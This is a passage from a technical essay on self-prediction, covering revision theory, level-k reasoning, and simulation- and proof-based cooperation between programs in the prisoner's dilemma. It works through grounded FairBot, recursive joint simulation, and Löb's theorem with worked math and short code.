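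Any rule for infinite stages has to preserve the values that have settled, but theorists disagree about sentences whose values keep changing, like the liar. Gupta at first returned these sentences to their starting values. Hans Herzberger, who developed the theory independently, made them all false. Gupta and Belnap later allowed either value.

Yaqūb objects that this freedom can create accidental connections. Suppose two unrelated liar sentences start with the same value. They change together at every finite stage, and if they also receive the same value at every infinite stage, "these two sentences have the same truth value" becomes stably true. He therefore makes the acceptable choices at one infinite stage depend on what happens at others. In 2019, Campbell-Moore proposed another amendment, which requires infinite stages to respect stable facts about whole sets of hypotheses as well as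 stable individual values.

The freedom to choose either value allows a reply to Cook. In his example, both sentences change value forever, so any combination of values is allowed at an infinite stage. Gupta and Belnap define a class of sequences that must eventually use every combination that remains available. Such a sequence therefore makes one sentence true and the other false at some stage. The next revision gives the consistent answer, which never changes again.

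This reply does not work in the commuter's case. While she alternates between the bus and the car, "she takes the train" is false at every stage. Because that value has settled, it must stay false at the infinite stage too. The revision theory therefore still yields no verdict in a case where the equilibrium view does.

Löwe worries that there are too many versions of the theory, each with its own rule and advantages, and that an account of something as basic as truth should not depend on such details. The versions are also hard to reason with. Philip Kremer proved in 1993 that for some definitions, no set of axioms and rules captures everything valid in Gupta and Belnap's two main transfinite systems. *Some Remarks on the Finite Theory of Revision* cites Philip Welch's result that the sets definable by transfinite revision can be highly complex whatever the rule for infinite stages.

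These objections are much weaker against finite definitions, which have a simple and complete method of proof and never need an infinite stage. Bruni classes rational choice as finite and truth as infinite. An agent that predicts which of finitely many acts it will perform can therefore ignore the dispute.

A robot that predicts probabilities sometimes needs a rule for choosing a value after infinitely many revisions. If it starts from a guess of 0 and revises each guess p to 0.2 + 0.6p, its guess changes at every finite stage but approaches 0.5. An infinite stage could take this limit, which further revision leaves unchanged. If the robot instead revises p to 1 − p, its guesses alternate between 0 and 1 and have no limit, so its value at the infinite stage would depend on the rule its designer chose.

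## Stopping the simulation at a fixed or a random depth

On the limit view, the depth at which a self-simulating agent stops is a practical constraint, and simulating deeper is always better. We could instead treat the cutoff as part of the agent. Two robots with the same response rule but different depths or starting guesses would then be different agents, so it would be no surprise if they acted differently. An agent with a definite cutoff always reaches an answer, even when its outputs would never settle as depth increased or its decision equation has no solution. Economists have used fixed cutoffs to describe how people reason about each other, and researchers on cooperation between programs have used random ones.

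### Level-k reasoning

In the guessing game, each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the average to be x should name about two thirds of x, so the response rule is F(x) = 2x/3. Its only fixed point is 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The rule is a contraction, so repeating it leads to 0 from any starting guess.

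In the theory of level-k reasoning, players stop well before that. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and names 50, the middle of the range. A level-1 player replies to level-0 players with 33, a level-2 player replies to level-1 players with 22, and a level-3 player replies to level-2 players with 15. Level k therefore corresponds to a simulation of depth k that starts from a guess of 50, except that the player simulates other people instead of themselves.

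In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 people in four sessions, offering a prize of about $13 for each round. In the first round the average choice was 36.73, so the winning target was roughly 25. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22. At most 10% were at level 3 or higher, and nobody chose 0.

A player who had worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would have lost, while a level-2 player would have come close to winning. So a player who could reason further may still stop at level 2 because she expects most other people to stop at level 1.

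The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In one session the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then to 20.2 and 16.7. Nagel took the previous round's average as the new starting guess and checked whether the players reasoned more deeply as they gained experience. The most common depth was 2 in every round. The choices moved towards the equilibrium because the starting guess kept falling.

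She also ran sessions in which the target was four thirds of the average. This rule has two solutions, a repelling one at 0 and an attracting one at 100. The first-round average was about 60, and by the fourth round 68% of the players chose 100. Both solutions are Nash equilibria, so predicting which one people would approach required knowing the starting guess and the direction of revision.

Level-k reasoning works less well as an account of an agent that predicts itself. A level-2 player may be right that other people are at level 1. But an agent of depth 2 predicts its own act by running a copy of depth 1, and the prediction is wrong unless the copy returns a solution. If everyone in the guessing game were at level 2, they would all expect an average of 33 and name 22, and the target would be 15. An agent that noticed this and went one level deeper would make a smaller mistake of the same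 kind. The robot that reverses its predictions need not improve with depth, since from a starting guess of 0 it is completely wrong about itself at every depth.

### One simulation in the prisoner's dilemma

Fixed cutoffs have a further drawback when agents use simulation to decide whether to trust each other. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma can either take 1 for itself (defect) or give 3 to the other player (cooperate). They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

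*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that takes the code of two AI agents, simulates them playing this game, and shows the real agents the result before they choose. The simulated agents have no such device. One might hope that each real agent would cooperate if the other cooperated in the simulation, which would give the simulated agents a reason to cooperate.

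However, agents that can see a simulation on the screen know that they are real, and nobody will react to what they do next. Each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does and whatever the screen showed. So both defect, and the simulated agents can't change this by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, as it would be without the device.

Adding more levels doesn't help if the agents know how many there are. If the device always runs exactly three nested simulations, an agent that sees three of them knows that it is real, so it defects.

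### Programs that can read each other

Cooperation becomes possible if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. A Nash equilibrium between such programs is called a program equilibrium. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's example, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects.

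Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate a general theorem that Tennenholtz proved in 2004. It is a folk theorem, the usual name for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

- The players could produce those payoffs, on average, by choosing their acts independently, at random if necessary.
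- Each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the most it can secure when the others do their best to hold it down.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do some very unequal outcomes. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 40% of the time, they average 1.2 and 3.6 respectively, and this can be an equilibrium. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow a great many bad outcomes along with the good ones.

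The copy-checking program is also fragile, because an extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect. Programs that respond to what an opponent does, rather than how its code is written, avoid this problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses programs that look for proofs about each other, but a program can also simply run its opponent.

### Grounded FairBot

The obvious program runs its opponent against itself and does whatever the opponent does. If both players submit it, neither program ever halts. Oesterheld's solution is to have the program cooperate with a small probability e without running anything:

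```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < e:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(fairbot)
```

This is called the grounded FairBot. When two of them meet, each run has a chance e of being the last, so the chain of simulations eventually ends, after an average of (1 − e)/e simulations, or 99 if e is 0.01.

Let P be the probability that a grounded FairBot cooperates with another one. It cooperates by default with probability e, and otherwise it copies a program that cooperates with probability P:

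P = e + (1 − e)P

Subtracting (1 − e)P from both sides gives eP = e, so P = 1 for every e above 0. If the default is to defect instead, the equation becomes P = (1 − e)P, and the only solution is P = 0, again for every e above 0. When e is 0, the equation is P = P, so every probability solves it, but the programs never halt.

The default has so much influence because some copy at the bottom of the chain always uses it, and every copy above repeats that copy's action. With e at 0.01, the outermost program uses its own default directly in only one game out of 100 on average, but it takes the default action in every game.

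If the two players choose different defaults, the outcome depends on how often each program stops. Suppose that program A cooperates by default with probability e, and program B defects by default with probability f. Then A cooperates with probability P = e + (1 − e)Q and B with probability Q = (1 − f)P, which gives

P = e / (e + f − ef)

If e and f are both 0.01, A cooperates about half the time. If f is 0.03 and e is still 0.01, A cooperates about a quarter of the time, because B's default is about three times as likely as A's to end the chain. When both stopping probabilities are small, how often A cooperates depends mostly on their ratio.

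It is also easy to check that a pair of grounded FairBots is an equilibrium. Suppose one player submits a different program, which cooperates with the FairBot with probability q. The FairBot then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, so the other program's average payoff is

3(e + (1 − e)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)q

If e is below 2/3, the program's expected payoff rises with q and reaches its maximum of 3 when the program always cooperates. A program that always defects gets 1 + 3e, or 1.03 when e is 0.01. Oesterheld compares the FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The FairBot's default action corresponds to tit for tat's move in the first round.

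In *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2026) suggested that the repeated simulation seemed wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could skip most of it by drawing the depth at random from the right distribution and passing the default act through the players' responses one after another. With two FairBots, each response returns the act it received, so the compiler could immediately determine that the result is cooperation.

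### One simulation per level gives one answer

The compiler's shortcut shows that grounding is self-simulation with a random depth. A robot can use it to predict itself. Suppose the robot runs one copy of itself, sees whether the copy turned its motor on, and responds to that. Let r(1) be its probability of turning its own motor on if the copy did, and r(0) the probability if the copy did not. If the copy's motor is on with probability p, the robot's motor is on with probability

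r(0) + (r(1) − r(0))p

This is a straight line, and its slope is between −1 and 1 because r(0) and r(1) are probabilities. Now let the robot stop with probability e and return a default d, which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The decision equation becomes

p = ed + (1 − e)(r(0) + (r(1) − r(0))p)

The slope of the right-hand side is at most 1 − e in absolute value, so the rule is a contraction, and by Banach's theorem there is always exactly one solution. The same holds with more than two acts. Given two possible distributions for the copy's act, we can draw a sample from each so that the samples differ only as often as the distributions require. When the samples agree, the robot responds in the same way, and stopping at random multiplies the remaining difference by 1 − e.

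The table gives the probability that the motor turns on for three robots of this kind:

| Response to the copy | e = 0.1, default off | e = 0.1, default on | e = 0.01, default off | e = 0.01, default on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does the same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| does the opposite | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| does the same 80% of the time | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.488 | 0.512 |

For the robot that does the opposite of its copy, the exact values are (1 − e)/(2 − e) with the motor off by default and 1/(2 − e) with it on. Both approach 0.5 as e shrinks, because a random depth is then almost equally likely to be odd or even. The default also stops mattering for the third robot, whose rule is 0.2 + 0.6p. With two possible acts, the default keeps its influence as e shrinks only if the robot does exactly what its copy does, in which case the equation without grounding is p = p and every value of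 p solves it.

With more acts, the default can matter in other cases too. Revision theory gave no verdict on the commuter who takes the train if she predicts the train, the car if she predicts the bus, and the bus if she predicts the car. With grounding, she certainly takes the train if that is her default. If her default is the bus, she takes the bus about half the time and the car the rest of the time.

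Grounding therefore always supplies an answer, but the default can determine what that answer is. Bob's chance of leaping across the chasm equals his confidence, so he is certain to get across if he grounds his prediction in success and certain to fall if he grounds it in failure. A designer who chooses a good default for him is making the choice for which Demski used the instrumental constraint. If the question is what Bob ought to predict, the default still needs a justification, as the starting guess does on the limit view.

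Running one copy also limits the rules that a robot can follow. The S-shaped rule 3p² − 2p³ is the probability that at least two of three independent copies turn their motors on, so a robot could follow it by running three copies and going with the majority. One copy is not enough, because a rule based on one sample is always a straight line in p. But if every copy runs three more, the simulation may never end.

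### Recursive joint simulation

The device of Kovarik and colleagues works much better when the agents don't know how deep the simulation goes. In their main version, the simulated agents also have the device, so they see a simulation of their own, and so on. Each attempt to run a simulation fails with probability e, say 1%. When one fails, the pair of agents at that level must act without seeing anything, and each pair above them then sees everything that happened at the levels below. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

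Agents that see 12 simulations know that there are 12 levels below them, but not whether there are any above. Suppose both agents use a strategy known as grim trigger, so each cooperates unless it has seen the other defect in some simulation. An agent that considers defecting has a chance e of being real, in which case it gains 1. With probability 1 − e it is in a simulation. The real agents will then see the defection and end up defecting themselves, which costs the agent's real counterpart 2. Cooperating is better if

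e × 1 < (1 − e) × 2

or e < 2/3. With a 1% failure rate, the expected gain from defecting is 0.01 and the expected loss is 1.98.

This calculation relies on the agent giving probability e to being real. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities to its own location, but Kovarik and colleagues show that most rival methods give the same answer here. By the time the agent chooses, it knows how many simulations ran below it, and at most one pair in the stack has seen that number.

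They also prove that the setting is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, meaning that any given strategies have the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last. In a repeated game that ends with probability e after each round, the chance of playing round t + 1 is (1 − e)^t. If every round counts and we multiply the payoffs by e, that round has weight e(1 − e)^t. If only the last round counts, the weight is the same, because e(1 − e)^t is the probability that round t + 1 is the last. It is also the probability that the device runs exactly t simulations.

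The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over. If e is small enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium. Agents can reach mutual cooperation this way, but they can also use grim trigger for extortion. For example, one agent might insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would agree to use the device only if they all expected to gain from it. This would rule out the worst outcomes but leave many others possible.

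So a random cutoff does not guarantee a single answer. The grounded FairBot has a single answer because its programmer fixed both the default and the response. In recursive joint simulation, the agents at the bottom choose for themselves, based on how they expect the agents above them to respond.

The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange when they receive only a list of earlier results. For example, a trusted third party could run two donors' programs this way to decide how much each will give to a charity. But if the programs needed access to the donors' real bank accounts, someone would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

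### A limited budget

In practice, nobody can pay for an unlimited number of simulations. Let s₀ be the probability that the device runs a first simulation, s₁ the probability that it runs another after one, and so on. The weight of the outcome with exactly t simulations is then

w_t = s₀ × s₁ × … × s_(t−1) × (1 − s_t)

Suppose the device continues with probability 0.8 each time but can run at most three simulations, so s₀, s₁ and s₂ are 0.8 and s₃ is 0. The weights are:

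- no simulations: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- one: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- two: 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128
- three: 0.8³ × 1 = 0.512

Kovarik and colleagues give these four weights for their own example, but their printed list of probabilities contains 0.8 four times. Four entries would allow a fourth simulation and give five weights (0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and 0.4096). Their formula and their description of a four-round game both require three entries, so the printed list seems to have one too many.

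The last weight, which is the largest, is for agents that have seen three simulations and so know that they are real. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect. Agents that have seen two simulations then know that nobody above them will reward cooperation, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies to agents that have seen one or none. It also rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

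Perfectly rational agents would defect at every level even if the limit were very distant. For example, if each simulation fails with probability 0.01 and the device can run at most 1,000 simulations, it reaches the limit about once in 23,000 runs. Agents that reason only two or three steps ahead, like most of Nagel's players, might never notice the problem. Cooperation can also survive in games with several equilibria, because the threat of switching to a worse equilibrium can support it even when everyone knows which round is the last.

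If one simulation always follows another up to the limit, the depth is certain. For example, with s₀ = s₁ = s₂ = 1 and s₃ = 0, the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the device makes no difference.

### Three or more players

With three players, a grounded program might have to run both of its opponents to determine what they do. Each run then starts 2 − 2e new runs on average. If e is below one half, this is more than one, so the runs tend to multiply faster than they end.

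Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely such a program is to halt. Let h(t) be the probability that it halts without going more than t levels deep. It can halt by using its default, or because both of the runs it starts halt within t − 1 levels:

h(t) = e + (1 − e)h(t − 1)²

At depth 0 the probability is e, which is less than e/(1 − e). If h(t − 1) is at most e/(1 − e), then by the formula h(t) is too. So when e is below one half, the probability of ever halting is at most e/(1 − e). This bound is about 67% when e is 0.4 and about 1% when e is 0.01.

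The same problem affects the robot that runs three copies of itself and follows the majority. Each run starts 3 − 3e new runs on average, so the robot is sure to halt only if e is at least 2/3. The slope of its rule is then at most 0.5, so the rule is a contraction, and the two solutions that made the starting guess matter disappear. More generally, if each level runs N independent copies, a small change in the copies' probabilities changes the response by at most N(1 − e) times as much. When N(1 − e) is below 1, the program halts and its equation has only one solution, so there can be several solutions only if the program runs so many copies that it might not halt.

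Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including itself, or keeps 2 for itself. If every program copies a random opponent and cooperates by default, nobody gains by defecting as long as e is at most 1/3. This works because players can punish a defector by defecting, without knowing who defected first.

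Simulating only one other player fails in a game where punishment has to target the right player. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8 for themselves, and player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. A player who defects gains 5, so player 1 and the remaining player must both punish, because each punishment reduces the defector's payoff by only 3. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

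### Shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first number below e. Suppose e is 0.01 and the list starts with 0.62, 0.35, 0.88 and 0.004. Each program then runs every program, including itself, on the list without its first number, then without its first two, and then without its first three. The last of these lists starts with 0.004, so every program that receives it acts immediately, and no chain of simulations can go more than three levels deep.

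The number of runs still grows very quickly. With three players and T numbers before the first one below e, each program sets off 4^T runs, counting its own. If e is 0.01, T averages 99, and 4^99 is about 4 × 10^59. But only 3 × 99 = 297 of the simulations are distinct, so programs that store and reuse results can finish in a manageable amount of time.

The programs can now observe several earlier "rounds" and all of the players, so they can follow any strategy for a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for these programs if they share the same value of e and punish any program that uses private random numbers. Oesterheld told Filan that this need for coordination is a drawback the original FairBot doesn't have. If players choose slightly different values of e, the programs still halt, but they no longer match a repeated game exactly.

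Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own. Its simulations are consistent with one another, but they don't match those of the other programs. One program's simulations may show everyone punishing a defector, while another's show only cooperation.

This makes some outcomes impossible. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Otherwise, if anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0. No pirate can guarantee itself more than 9, so the folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three cooperate.

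Now suppose that pirate 1's program defects three quarters of the time, using a random number that the others' simulations never cut off. Each of the other programs sees a defection in its own simulations at most three quarters of the time. Whether it does is independent of what pirate 1 really does and of what the other program sees. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 13 on average:

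9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Either way it does better than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues prove that more elaborate simulations can't solve the pirates' problem, provided that the acts the others choose don't affect whether the programs halt. But they also prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's act. The game in which player 1 must punish the right person is one of these, and cooperation is an equilibrium in it if e is below 1/6.

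Giving players different cutoffs can also help. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4 and runs no simulations, so player 1's program can simulate it any number of times without risking an endless loop.

One run is not enough, though. If player 1 sends the money whenever a single simulation returns the $4, player 2 could keep everything with probability q and get

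(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

on average. This is $2 when q is 0 but $2.25 when q is 1/4. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, player 2 gets

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³

which is highest when q is 0, so it pays player 2 to be honest. Cooper and colleagues show that their grounded programs cannot achieve this without shared randomness. It remains an open question exactly which outcomes other simulation-based programs can achieve without it.

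## Replacing simulation by proof

We can often tell what a program will do without running it. Suppose a program adds the first trillion odd numbers and then reports whether the total is a square. Running it takes a trillion additions, but the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², so we know it will report yes. An agent could try to predict itself or another agent by proof in the same way. Two programs that simulate each other never halt unless something like grounding stops them, but a proof about a program doesn't have to include a simulation of it.

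### Löb's theorem

Most work on this idea uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which lets PA express claims about its own proofs. The sentence □A, read "A is provable", means that some number codes a PA proof of A.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general theorem:

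If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The arrow means "if … then". Since everything PA proves is true, □A → A is true for every sentence A, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only for sentences A that PA can also prove. For example, if A is "0 = 1", then □A → A means that PA is consistent, and if PA could prove that, it would also prove that 0 = 1. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

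The proof uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → A. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → A is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. □L is provable too, because PA can check the proof of L line by line.
3. Together these give a proof of A. So □L → □A.
4. By assumption, □A → A. So □L → A.
5. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and by step 4 it can prove A.

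### Two FairBots

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use Löb's theorem to get programs to cooperate. Their FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent instead of running it:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fairbot) = cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates and B the sentence that the second does. From their code, PA can prove □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, so both programs find what they are looking for and cooperate. PA therefore proves

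□(A and B) → (A and B)

and by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, so it also works if they are in different programming languages. And as long as PA proves only truths about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Mutual defection looked just as consistent, since two programs that both defect give each other no reason to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues explain that two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. By the same argument, two programs that defect if they can prove that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Two grounded FairBots take their default action, whereas both of these proof-based pairs do the opposite of what they would do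 if their proof searches failed. In both designs, a choice by the programmer determines which of two consistent outcomes occurs.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved an open problem by proving that if a FairBot meets its mirror image, and both have the same limit on proof length, the FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and, in the paper's proof system, turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things, and since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot is the one that defects.

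A program that acts on proofs about its own action can behave unexpectedly. Suppose a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against everyone. If the program defects, the conditional is true because its first half is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore be enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

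### One solution up to provable equivalence

A FairBot playing against a copy of itself has the equation a ↔ □a, where a is the sentence "FairBot cooperates", ↔ means "if and only if", and □ means "it is provable that". This differs from an ordinary decision equation because the a on the right is inside the □.

In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a general result about such equations, the modal fixed-point theorem. Take any equation p ↔ φ(p), where φ combines sentences using □ and words like "and" and "not". If every p in φ(p) is inside a □, there is a sentence H that doesn't mention p and solves the equation:

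H ↔ φ(H)

Any other solution is provably equivalent to H.

Without the □, a self-referential equation can have no solution or more than one. "This sentence is not true" has no consistent value, and "This sentence is true" has two. If we replace "true" with "provable", each has exactly one solution. "This sentence is not provable" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", and "This sentence is provable" is equivalent to "0 = 0". Barasz and colleagues make a similar comparison with earlier work that looked for consistent combinations of the programs' actual outputs. In many interesting cases there were several such combinations or none, so that approach did not give them an algorithm.

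### Working out the solution in stages

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a simple way to find the solution. We evaluate the sentence at stage 0, then stage 1, and so on. At each stage, □A counts as true if A was true at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so everything counts as provable there.

| Stage | "This is provable" (two FairBots) | "This is not provable" | "This is not provable", checking only the last stage |
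|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | true | true |

The two FairBots cooperate at every stage. "This is not provable" is false at stage 0, where everything counts as provable. It is true from stage 1 on, because a sentence that is false at stage 0 never counts as provable at later stages. If □A depended only on the previous stage, as in the last column, the sentence would alternate between false and true forever, like the outputs of the rule 1 − p.

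The values must settle because □A depends on the value of A at every earlier stage. If A is false at any stage, □A is false at every later stage, so each □ can change only once, from true to false. If no □ changes between one stage and the next, none ever will. A sentence with n boxes therefore settles by stage n at the latest.

The value a sentence settles on is its actual truth value, but PA can prove the sentence only if it is true at every stage. So PA proves that the two FairBots cooperate, while "this is not provable" is true but has no proof in PA. Stage 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but it can't prove that it is. The method therefore has a reason to start where it does, whereas repeated self-simulation needs someone to supply a starting guess.

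Replacing simulation by proof also has a drawback, which we can see in a robot that turns its motor on unless it can prove that it will. The new decision equation has a solution, in which the motor turns on, but the robot has not predicted this. Unlike the original equation, which required a correct prediction, the new one allows the robot to make no prediction.

The same thing happens between two programs. Suppose FairBot meets a contrary program that cooperates unless it can prove that FairBot cooperates. If each responded to what the other actually did, there would be no solution, as in matching pennies. The stages give one:

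| Stage | FairBot cooperates | Contrary program cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

The contrary program cooperates, but FairBot can't prove that it does and so defects. Arbital's *Modal combat* derives an equivalent formula for the contrary program's act but calls the formula false. The formula is true, because it amounts to the claim that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

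### Limited proof length

FairBot as defined above is not strictly a program, because no program can always tell when a sentence has no proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that looks only at proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do when playing each other. Nobody gave a correct answer with a valid argument, and the most common guess was that neither program would find a proof, so both would defect.

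In fact they cooperate if k is large enough. Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a claim about the number k. In its simplest form, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Here p(k) is the claim that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. The proof follows the same steps as Löb's, while tracking the length of each proof. It works because the programs can prove facts about a search without running it. A single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. To apply it to their own limit, the programs only have to add a few lines containing that number. If k is 10^100, the number has 333 binary digits, so the whole proof fits easily within the limit.

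Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits. Both limits must be above some threshold, and each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The programs must also search through longer proofs when their opponent's code is long.

The theorem does not determine how large k has to be. Critch had to assume that a proof system can verify its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker form of this assumption for one specific system, and have checked the whole argument in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs. In their system, if a sentence has a proof of a given length, the system can prove that fact, and the length of this second proof grows at most as a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the first. They apply this only to proofs whose length grows like a power of log k, which is far smaller than k for large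 enough k. But even (log₂ k)^16 stays below k only once k passes about 3 × 10^32. Much shorter proofs of cooperation may exist, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

### The costs of using proofs

Duclaux and colleagues find out what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. Searching for these proofs by brute force is hopeless, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^130 strings of just 100 characters. A practical agent would need a much better way to find proofs.

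Some programs need to prove that a search will fail, which is also hard. FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot meets the second condition, but PA can't prove this, because FairBot's search succeeds at stage 0. PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent and so rules out stage 0. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

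When proofs have a limited length, a stronger system no longer solves the problem. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and the program defects, but proving that it defects takes more than k characters. Whether two PrudentBots with the same limit cooperate depends on whether they can prove within that limit that certain other searches fail. This is tied to an open question about how many characters a proof system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction.

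A third drawback is that the agent needs to know its opponent's code. An agent that can run its opponent but not read its code can simulate it, but has little to base a proof on. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that have only a probability for each candidate opponent. Such a program adds up the probabilities of the candidates that it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. This gives up FairBot's protection against exploitation, because the real opponent may not be one of those candidates. In their experiments with eight programs, a threshold of 0.5 allowed full cooperation in equilibrium once information about the opponent's behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about which program it was, while a threshold of 1 required removing all of it.

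The choice of proof system matters less for FairBot than one might expect. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot using PA+1 cooperates with one using PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, even though the two systems contradict each other. However, the second FairBot is easy to exploit. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction always defects, but this FairBot "proves" that the opponent will cooperate.

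An agent that relies on proof also can't act on probabilities, so FairBot treats an opponent that almost certainly cooperates the same way as one that certainly defects. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns probabilities to sentences before they are proved or disproved. An author on Arbital also came to prefer it for decision theory, because it can do more than provability logic.

### When a prover meets a simulator

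Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other. Let G be the sentence that a grounded FairBot cooperates with a proof-based FairBot, and F the sentence that the proof-based FairBot cooperates in return. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so □G → F. The grounded FairBot either cooperates by default or copies its opponent, so F → G. Together these give □G → G, so G is provable by Löb's theorem and both programs cooperate.

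This depends on the grounded FairBot's default. If it defected by default with probability e, nobody could prove that it would cooperate, because sometimes it wouldn't. The proof-based FairBot would then always defect, and the grounded one would defect too, either by default or by copying its opponent.

PrudentBot needs a small change. A grounded FairBot cooperates with probability e even against a program that always defects, so PrudentBot can't prove that FairBot would certainly defect against that program. Oesterheld instead lets PrudentBot accept a defection probability of at least θ. The two then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − e, which is 0.99 when e is 0.01. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability e.

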